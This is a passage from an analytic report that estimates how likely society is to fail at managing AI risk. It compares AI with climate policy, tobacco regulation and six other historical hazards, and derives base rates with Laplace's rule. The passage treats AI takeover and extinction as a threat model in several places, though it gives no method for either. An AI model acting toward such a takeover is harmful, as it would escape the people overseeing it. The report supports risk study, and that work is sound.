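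Some climate damage is irreversible, though on a smaller scale than the loss of humanity's future. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* quotes UNEP's warning that "the collapse of habitability has already begun" on low-lying islands. Lost species won't return if temperatures later fall. When an island becomes uninhabitable, the failure is total for its people, but it doesn't show that humanity has lost control of its future. The climate case therefore counts as a failure when estimating P(F | H), the probability of management failure given the hazard, but it provides no example of such a failure leading to extinction.

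The same record can also be read more favourably. According to La Opinión's *Cinco años sin avances*, Climate Action Tracker finds that international commitments lowered projected warming by about one degree in the five years after Paris. Adding that degree to today's projection of 2.7°C puts the earlier projection near 3.7°C. Governments have thus closed about 45% of the gap between 3.7°C and 1.5°C, or 59% of the gap between 3.7°C and 2°C. If they met every net-zero target, warming would be just under 2°C.

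Since the Paris Agreement, renewable electricity capacity has also grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). UNEP reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had reduced emissions. Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before.

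But projected warming is only a forecast, and it has stopped falling. Climate Action Tracker's estimate for current policies was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, fell to 2.6°C in 2025 and is now 2.7°C again. Some apparent progress also comes from how pledges are counted. In 2026, UNEP found a smaller gap between what countries had pledged and what their policies would deliver, largely because the United States had left the Paris Agreement and its pledge no longer counted.

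The 0.4% fall in fossil emissions expected for 2026 is similarly ambiguous. Solar and wind power contributed, but so did the war in Iran, which raised oil prices. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the scientists behind the estimate, expects emissions to rebound when the oil shock ends, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

If management failure means not doing enough to prevent serious harm in time, climate policy has failed, because serious harm is happening and more is now unavoidable. Society did react, however, and it avoided the worst path. An analyst who records each case only as "failed" or "managed" misses this partial success. That matters for AI because doing half of what is needed might halve the damage from warming, whereas taking half of the precautions needed to control a dangerous AI system might prevent no harm.

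### What climate scientists expected

Journalists have twice asked IPCC authors how much warming they expect, which is a direct way of asking experts whether society will manage a risk. In 2021, Nature contacted the 233 living scientists who wrote the IPCC's latest volume on physical science, and 92 replied. Jeff Tollefson reported in *Top climate scientists are sceptical that nations will rein in global warming* that six in ten respondents expected at least 3°C by 2100. Only 4% thought the world would meet the 1.5°C goal.

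In 2024, the Guardian surveyed a broader group, the lead authors and review editors of all IPCC reports since 2018, and 380 of the 843 people it contacted replied. Damian Carrington's article, *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target*, reported that 77% of respondents expected at least 2.5°C of warming. Almost half expected at least 3°C, and 6% thought the world would stay within 1.5°C. Nearly three quarters blamed a lack of political will, and 60% blamed corporate interests.

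Climate Action Tracker projected 2.7°C of warming under current policies in both 2021 and 2024. The typical respondent was more pessimistic than this in 2021 but close to it in 2024, at between 2.5°C and 3°C. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) notes that UNEP's 2024 projection for current policies was higher, at 3.1°C. The gap between the typical 2024 response and Climate Action Tracker's projection was therefore no larger than the gap between the two projections.

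A projection holds policy fixed and calculates the temperature, whereas the scientists also had to predict what governments would do. Someone who expects governments to strengthen their policies should give a figure below the projection. Most of Nature's respondents gave a higher one, so they either expected governments to backslide or thought the climate would warm more than the models implied. Their answers don't show which, just as a researcher's single estimate of the probability of extinction from AI doesn't show how much they trust governments.

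The scientists' scepticism about promises has been justified so far. Governments have made new pledges since the Nature survey, but the projection for current policies hasn't improved. UNEP also no longer expects warming to stay within 1.5°C. Missing that limit was easy to predict by 2021, though, because meeting it would have required emissions to fall by nearly half within a decade. Whether warming will end nearer 2°C or 3°C is harder to predict and won't be known for decades.

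These surveys had response rates of 39% and 45%, which makes them less vulnerable to non-response bias than the surveys of AI researchers. In the 2021 survey, the share expecting at least 3°C of warming could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on how the non-respondents would have answered. That range is wide, but the equivalent range for the share of AI researchers giving at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% to 95%. However, Nature's respondents were physical scientists and had no more professional knowledge of legislatures than AI researchers have.

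It would be easy to ask AI researchers a similar question about what they expect governments to have done by the time dangerous systems exist, separately from how dangerous they expect those systems to be. However, there would be nothing to check their pessimism against. Climate modellers can calculate warming from emissions, but nobody can calculate how much danger current AI policies would leave.

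### Why governments acted slowly, and whether the reasons apply to AI

Cutting emissions costs money now, and most of the benefit comes decades later. The effect of one country's cuts is also too small for its government to show voters before the next election. UNEP estimates that five years of CO2 emissions at current levels raise peak warming by around 0.1°C. China produces 32% of fossil emissions, so even if it stopped emitting for five years, it would prevent only about 0.03°C of warming.

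Like climate policy, restrictions on AI would cost money immediately, but the harm they aim to prevent may occur within a current politician's career. The forecasting panel's experts implied roughly a one in six chance of a major AI disaster by 2031. If that is right, a government that acts today could benefit from its own caution.

Cutting emissions also benefits the whole world, while each country pays for its own cuts. Economists call this a collective-action problem. Suppose a cut costs a country c and prevents damage worth b worldwide, of which the country would have suffered a share s. The country gains from acting alone only if s × b is greater than c, but the world gains whenever b is greater than c. If the cut costs $10 billion and prevents $50 billion of damage, a country with a 4% share gets back $2 billion. It will refuse to make the cut, although the world would be $40 billion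 better off.

When UNEP published its 2025 report, the US State Department objected that environmental agreements "must not place undue burdens on the US", according to Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025). Johan Rockström, director of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, says in an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times that other countries do less to address climate change when the largest historical polluter does little.

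A country that believed in the danger from AI would have a stronger selfish reason to act than it does on climate change. If restraint by the United States lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 3.4 million American lives in expectation. No single country's emission cuts offer its own citizens a comparable benefit. But restraint may not lower the risk if a rival builds the same system a few months later. The restrained country would then face the same danger and also lose its lead, whereas cutting emissions doesn't give a country's rivals a decisive military advantage.

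Partial cooperation also helps less with AI than with climate change. If countries responsible for 90% of emissions stopped emitting, warming would slow by roughly 90%. If nine out of ten AI developers became perfectly safe and the tenth ran a 20% risk of disaster, the world would still face that 20% risk. The Delphi experts considered racing between developers or states a serious risk.

Companies and countries that sell fossil fuels have fought restrictions for decades, and some companies funded campaigns to cast doubt on the science, as tobacco companies had. Opposition from producers remains effective. At COP31, the UN climate conference held in Türkiye in November 2026, more than 130 parties rejected a draft agreement that left out the transition away from fossil fuels. Russia and a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia blocked any mention of it. The conference ended without an overall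 agreement for the first time since 2009, according to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026).

The AI industry is more divided than the coal industry was. In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a US political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. But some of the most alarming estimates of AI risk come from people inside the companies, such as Hubinger at Anthropic. Senior staff at coal companies did not publicly estimate a 10% chance that their product would kill everyone. These public estimates make a long campaign to deny the danger harder to sustain, but a company can admit that its product is dangerous and still lobby against a law that would slow it down.

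Climate agreements are weak partly because no one can punish a country that breaks its promise. The United States pledged to cut emissions by at least 61% from 2005 levels by 2035, but dropped the target after cutting them by about 17%. Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that only 60 countries, responsible for 63% of emissions, had submitted or announced a new plan with a 2035 target by the September 2025 deadline. The consensus rule, which let a minority block the agreement in Türkiye, makes stronger terms hard to adopt.

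An international agreement on AI would face the same difficulty because a powerful state could leave it just as freely. Within one country, enforcement could be much easier. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models with a single directive, whereas it could not have changed the fuel in millions of cars that way. The directive shows that a government can act quickly against an AI company, but not that it will do so for safety reasons or that other governments will follow.

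### Where the comparison breaks down

AI is developing faster than the climate is warming, which makes failure more likely. Governments began to discuss AI regulation seriously in 2023. If that year corresponds to the first IPCC report, an AI equivalent of the Paris Agreement would come 25 years later, in 2048. AI researchers' date for machines doing every task is six years before that, but their date for every occupation is fifty years after it.

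Expected deadlines can also move closer. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, scientists expected long-term warming to reach 1.5°C around 2045. The European climate service Copernicus now expects it in 2029, which cuts the warning time from thirty years to about fourteen. Similarly, AI researchers' estimate of when machines will be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. In both cases, a plan timed to the original date would be too late for the revised one.

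The small number of leading AI developers makes success more likely. A climate agreement has to influence what billions of people burn across many countries (UNEP counted 63 whose emissions had fallen and 124 whose emissions had risen), whereas an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI development. This advantage shrinks if dangerous systems become cheap to build. Having few participants also gives each one more power to block a deal.

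Scientists agree about climate change far more than AI researchers agree about the risk of extinction from AI. A government that wants to delay AI regulation can easily find a distinguished researcher who thinks the danger is negligible. This disagreement should make failure to manage AI risk more likely, but perhaps only a little, because even strong agreement among scientists didn't produce a fast response to climate change. Fossil emissions rose by about two thirds after the first IPCC report.

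Differences in visible harm could make AI risk easier or harder to manage than climate change. For years, governments had to act on climate forecasts before most voters could feel any warming, whereas AI might cause obvious accidents much earlier. It would also be easier to assign blame for an accident traceable to one company's system than for a heatwave. But visible harm hasn't been enough to make climate policy succeed. 2024 was the first year to average more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, yet fossil emissions set a record in 2025 and the 2026 conference collapsed. If AI gives no clear warning before a catastrophe, governments won't have even that pressure to act.

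Warming is partly reversible in principle. Returning to 1.5°C would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, or a little over 4 billion tonnes a year. Planting forests can do some of this. New removal technologies currently remove about 2 million tonnes a year, which offsets less than 30 minutes of fossil emissions, so they would have to grow about 2,000-fold to do the job alone. A government that acts too late on climate therefore has a poor chance to reverse the damage, but it would have no chance after an AI takeover. A delay that counts as a late response in the record of climate policy could be an irreversible loss with AI.

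Climate policy also benefited from substitutes for fossil fuels. Much of the improvement since the Paris Agreement came from solar panels, batteries and wind turbines becoming cheap enough that countries wanted them anyway, which weakened the collective-action problem without treaty enforcement. The AI equivalent would be a safe system that works as well as an unsafe one and costs little more. In his third step, Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones. In that case, governments would have to pay for safe systems or force companies to use them. Solar panels needed decades of public subsidy before they could undercut coal, and emissions kept rising in the meantime.

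## Tobacco regulation as a historical analogue

The campaigns that fossil-fuel companies funded against climate science followed a pattern that cigarette companies had set decades earlier. Researchers know an unusual amount about the cigarette campaign because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their internal documents. They have also estimated how many Americans died from smoking and how many deaths tobacco control prevented, so they can quantify how well society responded.

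### From the first studies to 2026

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* dates the first solid evidence to several articles published in 1950. In 1952, Reader's Digest, then a leading source of medical information for Americans, ran an article called "Cancer by the carton".

The companies replied in 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies, reports that it reached an estimated 43 million readers. The companies called their customers' health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration" in their business and promised to cooperate with public health officials.

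On 11 January 1964, US Surgeon General Luther Terry released the report of a committee that had reviewed some 7,000 scientific articles. *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use* credits it with first classing smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Congress then required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. Tougher measures took much longer:

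| Year | Event | Years since the 1950 studies | Years since the 1964 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | "Frank Statement" | 4 | – |
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report | 14 | 0 |
| 1966 | Compulsory packet warnings in the US | 16 | 2 |
| 1971 | US ban on broadcast advertising | 21 | 7 |
| 1998 | Settlement between US states and the largest companies | 48 | 34 |
| 2005 | World Health Organization (WHO) tobacco convention takes effect | 55 | 41 |
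| About 2005 | US smoking rate falls to half its 1965 level | 55 | 41 |
| 2009 | US act lets the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco | 59 | 45 |

The date by which smoking halved is an interpolation. *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact* gives smoking rates of 42% of American adults in 1965 and 16.8% in 2014, and *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections* gives 23.2% for 2000. A straight line between the 2000 and 2014 figures reaches 21%, half the 1965 rate, in about 2005. The second paper also gives 56.9% for 1955, and starting from that rate would move the halving to about 1990. But smoking would then have dropped by 15 percentage points in the decade before packet warnings, which is hard to believe, so the surveys probably measured different things.

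The US smoking rate was down to 9.1% in 2025, according to *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026). Smoking and second-hand smoke still cause more than 480,000 American deaths a year, according to the official estimate quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Cigarette smoking rates in US hit historic low among adults* (2026). Health officials were already using roughly that number more than a decade ago, so the current toll may be lower. It won't have fallen as fast as smoking has, because deaths lag changes in smoking by about 16 years.

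Estimating how slowly society reacts from the history of tobacco requires choosing a start date and an end date. The lag is two years from the 1964 report to packet warnings, and 59 years from the 1950 studies to full federal regulation in 2009. Starting in 1950 may be unfair to governments, since scientists hadn't yet reached a consensus, but it is too generous to stop at the 1966 warnings, when companies could still advertise on television. A lag of 45 years, from consensus to a regulator with real powers, seems the fairest figure for the United States. If the same lag applied to AI, counting from 2023, governments would have such a regulator in 2068. That is 26 years after AI researchers' date for machines doing every task and 30 years before their date for every occupation.

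Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year worldwide, according to WHO's *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). The share of adults who use it fell from 26.2% in 2010 to 19.5% in 2024 (UN News, 2025). The WHO convention has 183 parties, covering more than 90% of the world's population. Yet only 41 countries, with 12% of the world's population, tax tobacco as heavily as WHO recommends, although WHO considers taxes the most cost-effective measure. A count of countries that sign an AI treaty could likewise badly overstate how well they are managing the risk.

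### How the companies slowed regulation down

In 1999 the US government sued the largest cigarette companies for fraud and racketeering. Judge Gladys Kessler heard 84 witnesses and wrote an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Kessler (2006) found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny the link between smoking and disease, even though they recognised it in internal documents. An appeals court upheld most of her judgment in 2009.

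The campaign relied heavily on funding scientists. In 1954 the companies set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous and looked for research attributing lung cancer to other causes, such as keeping pet birds. The grants also made the companies look responsible. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

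The companies only needed to create doubt about whether cigarettes were harmful, not convince anyone that they were safe. A 1969 document from the manufacturer Brown & Williamson, which SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces, contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described nearly twenty years of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". His memo, quoted by SourceWatch, also mentions encouraging more research as the only way to settle the question. A politician who agreed that more research was needed could put off a decision without seeming to side with the industry.

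Lobbyists delayed specific decisions too. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how the manufacturer Philip Morris delayed a risk assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency for two and a half years, until December 1992, with a strategy it called "sand in the gears". In Britain, companies offered voluntary agreements on marketing and packet labels. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document as evidence that the companies knew these agreements were ineffective and promoted them to prevent binding rules.

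The companies also appealed to personal choice. Panzer defended the public's right to smoke in his memo, and companies later used the same idea as a defence in court. In Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007), the historian Robert Proctor describes companies telling juries that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers were to blame for their own illnesses. The companies had spent decades telling the same smokers that the harm was unproven.

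Even a court defeat took little time or money from the tobacco companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Judge Kessler imposed only minor sanctions. She ordered the companies to publish corrective statements, but the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* notes that they appealed for years and did not run the statements until 2017 and 2018.

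The documents are strong evidence that the companies meant to cause delay, but they don't show how much of the 45 years was due to the companies. Cigarettes are addictive, and restricting them in 1965 would have annoyed the 42% of adults who smoked. Other institutions share the blame. Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* accuses governments, universities and health organisations of preferring funding for endless research over action. The two-and-a-half-year delay at the Environmental Protection Agency is one of the few whose length has been measured, and it concerns a single document. Tobacco therefore can't show how quickly governments would regulate an industry that didn't resist.

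### Grading the response

In *Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-related Premature Deaths*, Holford, Meza and colleagues (2014) estimated how many deaths tobacco control averted in the United States. They reconstructed the smoking histories of Americans born in each year since 1864, then modelled how many people would have smoked if tobacco control had never begun. They then applied the death rates of smokers and non-smokers to the actual and hypothetical histories and compared the number of deaths.

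Holford and colleagues estimate that smoking caused 17.7 million deaths from 1964 to 2012 and that control averted another 8.0 million. Without control there would have been 25.7 million deaths, so the share averted is

8.0 / (17.7 + 8.0) = 0.31

The study's lower and upper scenarios, with 7.4 and 8.3 million deaths averted, give shares of 29.5% and 31.9%. This range is narrow because it covers only the scenarios the researchers considered plausible. The true share is lower if many people would have quit smoking without any public campaign, for instance because their doctors told them to.

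University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general's tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014) reports that the share of premature smoking deaths averted by tobacco control also rose, from 11% in the first decade to 48% from 2004 to 2012. Had tobacco control averted 48% throughout, it would have prevented about 12.3 million deaths, 4.3 million more than it did. No government could have averted 48% in 1964, because smoking had already done many people lasting damage. But the 4.3 million gives a sense of how many deaths a slow start can allow.

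As with climate policy, classifying tobacco control as simply a success or a failure would leave out most of this. Kenneth Warner, who worked on the estimate, called tobacco control one of the greatest public health successes of the past half century and, in the same statement, smoking the most important avoidable cause of premature death. Both are accurate, but the share of deaths averted is more informative.

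The grade can also fall again. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking*, reports that the Trump administration eliminated the federal Office on Smoking and Health and its advertising campaign, which by one estimate had helped more than a million people quit. Smoking deaths lag smoking by many years, so any harm from the cuts would hardly appear in mortality figures before the 2040s.

For AI, the early figure of 11% may matter more than the average of 31%. Suppose AI has a constant 1% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and regulation removes 11% of that risk in its first decade, the same proportion by which tobacco control reduced deaths. The chance of catastrophe over the decade falls only from 9.6% to 8.6%. If regulation were as effective as tobacco control was by 2004–2012, the chance would fall to 5.1%. Tobacco control could improve slowly because society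 could still do better after each year's deaths, which would not be true after an irreversible AI catastrophe.

### Comparing AI companies with tobacco companies

Abdalla and Abdalla compare the tobacco industry's funding of universities with funding from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They searched for grants or awards from these companies to computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Of the 149 faculty whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received at least one. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 (58%) had. When they also counted past employment and support during graduate study, 32 of these 33 had a financial tie.

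These numbers are good evidence that industry money is common in the field, but weaker evidence that companies use it as the tobacco companies did. Funding information was missing for 16 of the 49 ethics researchers, so the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Of the 83 AI researchers with known funding, 48 had received company money. That is 58%, the same share as among ethics researchers with known funding, so companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general rather than seeking out the ones who study ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla warn that their four elite universities may not be typical. They do not claim that technology companies intend to influence academics, but argue that funding can bias research even without such intent, because academics who need grants have a reason to choose questions that funders like.

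Abdalla and Abdalla also found closer parallels. In internal documents leaked in 2020, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research on certain topics. Several companies set up ethics boards and partnerships that outside members came to see as powerless. But some of the comparison is rhetorical. Abdalla and Abdalla say they chose tobacco partly because readers react badly to it, having found that academics otherwise dismissed the problem. They were also writing two years before ChatGPT, mainly about fairness and other present harms. Their evidence is about influence over research and doesn't directly concern the risk of catastrophe.

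A few large companies dominate both industries, which makes joint lobbying easier to fund. The tobacco companies funded the Tobacco Institute in proportion to their market shares, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*, and AI investors and executives now have their own political fund, Leading the Future. AI companies have also favoured voluntary commitments, as tobacco companies did, and the British tobacco agreements make such commitments less reassuring.

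The differences matter more for estimating failure, and some of them make AI the harder case. Tobacco researchers could study smokers and count deaths without the companies' permission. Outside researchers often can't examine an AI system unless its developer gives them access, as Abdalla and Abdalla point out, and nobody can count deaths from a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Researchers are also already so divided about the risk of extinction that an AI company would have little need to manufacture doubt about it.

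AI also offers much larger benefits than cigarettes do. Abdalla and Abdalla say that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which was not true of tobacco companies. Opponents of restricting AI can therefore point to real benefits that society would lose.

The personal-choice argument is much weaker for AI than for tobacco. Smokers mostly harm themselves, although WHO attributes over 1.6 million deaths a year to second-hand smoke. An AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used the technology. Companies could still argue that adults should be free to choose a risky chatbot, but that doesn't justify a system that might kill everyone.

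### What the companies' warnings mean

As late as 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. By contrast, in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.

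On a favourable reading, AI companies mean what they say about the risk, and this makes society more likely to manage it. Tobacco companies hid what they knew because they feared for their share prices, and their secrecy left the public confused for years. By contrast, politicians who want to regulate AI can quote the industry's own leaders.

On the sceptical reading, the warnings serve the companies' interests. A product that could end civilisation sounds powerful, which may attract investors. Licensing could keep out smaller competitors that can't afford to comply, and asking for regulation gives a company a say in the rules. The "Frank Statement" also accepted responsibility and promised cooperation, but the companies that signed it spent the next four decades obstructing public health officials. Warnings might even help an AI company in court after a disaster, because the company could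 use a version of the defence that Proctor describes and argue that everyone knew the risks and chose to go ahead.

Both readings can be true of the same company, since its researchers and its lobbyists may want different things. The company's behaviour towards binding rules matters more than its sincerity to the probability that society fails to manage AI risk.

A company's support for a law that would seriously cut its own profits is better evidence of sincerity than a public warning is. Suppose a sincere company has a 90% chance of warning the public and a self-interested one has a 60% chance. An observer who starts at even odds should then be only 60% confident that a company that warns is sincere. Now suppose a sincere company has a 60% chance of supporting such a law and a self-interested one has a 10% chance. A company's support should then raise the observer's confidence from 50%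 to 86%. These percentages are invented, but a warning will be weak evidence whenever both kinds of company have good reasons to give one.

Comparing companies' public statements with their private ones would be a more direct test. Outsiders had to wait about forty years to do this with tobacco companies. Researchers published the first study based on the industry's internal documents in 1995, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million of them. If AI companies' internal risk assessments match their public warnings, tobacco will be a much weaker analogue. Regulators could check this far sooner than they did with tobacco by requiring companies to disclose those assessments.

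## From single cases to a base rate

Climate policy and tobacco regulation both moved slowly, so an analyst who studied only these two cases would expect governments to fail with AI as well. Someone who studied only the treaty that protects the ozone layer would expect them to succeed. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, shows how much the choice matters. It estimates the chance of failure in the next case as

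(failures + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that every failure rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely before we look at any cases. This is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the observed cases, so the estimate is 50% with no cases and never reaches 0% or 100%.

Tobacco alone gives a failure probability of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 67%, and ozone alone gives 33%. Climate and tobacco together give 75%, while two successes would give 25%. With so few cases, the estimate depends largely on which ones are chosen.

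### Four dangers that societies handled better

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* notes that it is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

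The Montreal Protocol has phased out 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day*. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Even with this success, some damage is expected to last for almost eighty years after the treaty.

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to how well the treaty works. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the 2026 hole grew so large because winds kept the cold air over Antarctica unusually isolated. At its peak it covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting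 substances were still at their 2000 level.

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than people once feared. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that by the 1970s "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) counts only ten states that have ever built them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, dismantled its arsenal. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, nine states had nuclear weapons in 2023, and only three of those acquired them after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

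Other factors besides the treaty also limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Alliances with the United States gave countries such as Japan less need for a bomb of their own, and suppliers restricted exports of nuclear material. Some governments used force, as Israel did when it bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007. The record on nuclear war is harder to judge, because the fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 could reflect luck as well as good management.

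Biologists acted on the danger of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, before it had hurt anyone. In the early 1970s some of them worried that modified microbes might cause cancer in people. They voluntarily stopped certain experiments, and about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to decide what to do next. They agreed that research should continue under specific restrictions, which US guidelines then included. Five Soviet scientists attended and agreed.

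Nobody knows how much harm Asilomar prevented. No epidemic followed, but regulators later relaxed the rules and still none came, so the original danger may have been small. If so, Asilomar shows that scientists can respond quickly to a warning, but it doesn't help estimate P(F | H), the probability of management failure given the hazard, because that estimate requires cases where the hazard was real.

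Aviation is a case of learning from accidents. Airlines began regular international passenger flights in 1919, and the United States passed a law in 1926 to license pilots and certify aircraft. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created a new federal aviation agency. Investigators look for the cause of each serious crash, and regulators then order changes to other aircraft and to training. A passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight has fallen by well over 90% since about 1970. The system can still fail, as it did when two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Learning from accidents works in aviation because the world survives every crash and can use what investigators learn.

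### Two slower responses

British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain began to regulate the dust in some factories in 1931 but did not ban the last type of asbestos in use until 1999.

Companies began selling leaded petrol in the United States in 1923. The next year, workers making the additive died of lead poisoning, and in 1925 public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes might slowly poison the public too. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued rules in 1973 to gradually reduce the lead in petrol, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

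### Coding the eight cases

These six cases, together with climate and tobacco, are enough for a worked example. To count failures, an analyst needs a rule that someone else could apply and get the same result. The example uses two:

- Under the strict rule, society failed if more than 20 years passed between the first credible warning and binding rules aimed at controlling the danger itself. A warning label doesn't count.
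- Under the lenient rule, society failed only if it still hasn't stopped the problem from getting worse.

The dates for aviation, tobacco and leaded petrol are American, and those for asbestos are British.

| Case | Warning to binding rules | Strict | Lenient | Reason for the lenient coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1974 to 1987 (13 years) | Managed | Managed | Almost all the harmful substances are gone |
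| Nuclear proliferation | 1945 to 1970 (25 years) | Failed | Managed | Far fewer states built the bomb than Kennedy feared |
| Recombinant DNA | About 1973 to 1975 (2 years) | Managed | Managed | The disease people feared never appeared |
| Aviation | 1919 to 1926 (7 years) | Managed | Managed | Flying has become much safer |
| Climate | 1979 to now (47 years so far) | Failed | Failed | Emissions have not begun a consistent decline |
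| Tobacco | 1950 to 2009 (59 years) | Failed | Managed | Smoking rates have fallen a long way |
| Asbestos | 1898 to 1931 (33 years) | Failed | Managed | Many countries have banned it |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 to 1973 (48 years) | Failed | Managed | No country still sells it for cars |

The strict rule finds five failures in eight cases, and the lenient rule finds one:

- strict: (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 60%
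- lenient: (1 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 20%

Some of these codings are debatable. The aviation entry counts the years from the first airlines to the first federal law, although flying remained dangerous for decades. Someone who thinks adequate rules came only with the agency created in 1958 would count 39 years and a sixth failure, raising the strict estimate to 70%. Under the lenient rule, nuclear proliferation counts as managed because the danger is defined as more states getting the bomb. An analyst more worried about nuclear war could count a second failure because the existing nuclear powers are modernising their arsenals, which would raise the lenient estimate to 30%.

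Changing the list or the rule has these effects:

| Change | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 60% | 20% |
| Drop ozone | 67% | 22% |
| Drop climate | 56% | 11% |
| Allow 10 years instead of 20 | 70% | – |
| Allow 30 years instead of 20 | 50% | – |
| Give more weight to feared worldwide disasters | 54% | 25% |
| Give more weight to industries that fought regulation | 75% | 29% |

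In the last two rows, the analyst gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 for its similarity to AI, then applies Laplace's rule to the summed weights. The first set gives nuclear weapons and recombinant DNA a weight of 1, because both were new technologies that people feared would cause a worldwide disaster. Ozone and climate get 0.5, and the other four cases get 0.25. The strict failures then have a total weight of 2.25 out of 4, which gives (2.25 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 54%. The second set gives climate, tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol a weight of 1, because large industries resisted regulation in all four, and gives the rest 0.25.

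Dropping ozone or climate moves the estimate by at most 9 percentage points, and these weights move it by at most 15. Switching from the strict rule to the lenient one moves it by 40, so defining failure deserves more effort than perfecting the list of cases. For AI, the strict rule is more relevant if dangerous systems will arrive within about 20 years and could do irreversible harm, because a response that took 59 years would come too late. The lenient rule is more relevant if the danger develops more slowly and society can survive it while learning to manage it.

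Eight cases are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, even with a fixed list and a fixed rule. If the cases are independent and the assumptions behind Laplace's rule hold, there is a 90% chance that the underlying failure rate lies between 34% and 83% under the strict rule, and between 4% and 43% under the lenient one. These ranges are probably too narrow because the cases are not fully independent. The same few governments handled most of the eight dangers, and some industries copied one another's tactics. With a correlation of 0.2 between cases, the eight would provide only as much information as about 3.3 independent cases, by the formula used earlier for the language models' estimates.

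### Testing whether a case resembles AI

An analyst who chooses the weights after seeing the results can get almost any answer. It is safer to list the features that should affect how well society responds, score every case on them, and only then look at which cases failed.

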